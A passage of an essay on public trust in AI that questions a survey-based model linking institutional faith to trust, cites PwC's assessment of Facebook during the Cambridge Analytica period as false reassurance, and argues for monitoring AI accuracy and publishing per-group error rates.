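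On regulation, the main evidence is a statistical model by Gillespie and colleagues. Of the influences they compared, people's faith in institutions best predicted trust in AI, with a weight of 0.62, followed by expected benefits (0.23), knowledge of AI (0.11) and concern about risks (−0.08). Gillespie and colleagues take this as a strong argument for better laws, but it is a correlation, and people who already trust AI may assume that the law is adequate. "Faith in institutions" also includes confidence that companies and governments will use AI in the public interest, which overlaps with trust in AI itself. 83% of respondents did not know of any law or policy on AI in their own country, so most of them can't have been judging particular rules.

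Facebook's history shows how an independent check can give people false reassurance. The accounting firm PwC, Facebook's outside assessor under the 2012 settlement, examined February 2015 to February 2017 and concluded that the company's privacy controls were working effectively. For more than half of that time, Facebook employees knew that Kogan had passed data to Cambridge Analytica.

Monitoring AI systems for accuracy and reliability deserves more attention as a remedy. In the 47-country survey, 84% said they would be more willing to trust a system if someone did this monitoring. Publishing error rates for each group would give people grounds for trust or distrust that don't depend on how reassuring an explanation sounds. The public never had such figures for Kogan's scores.
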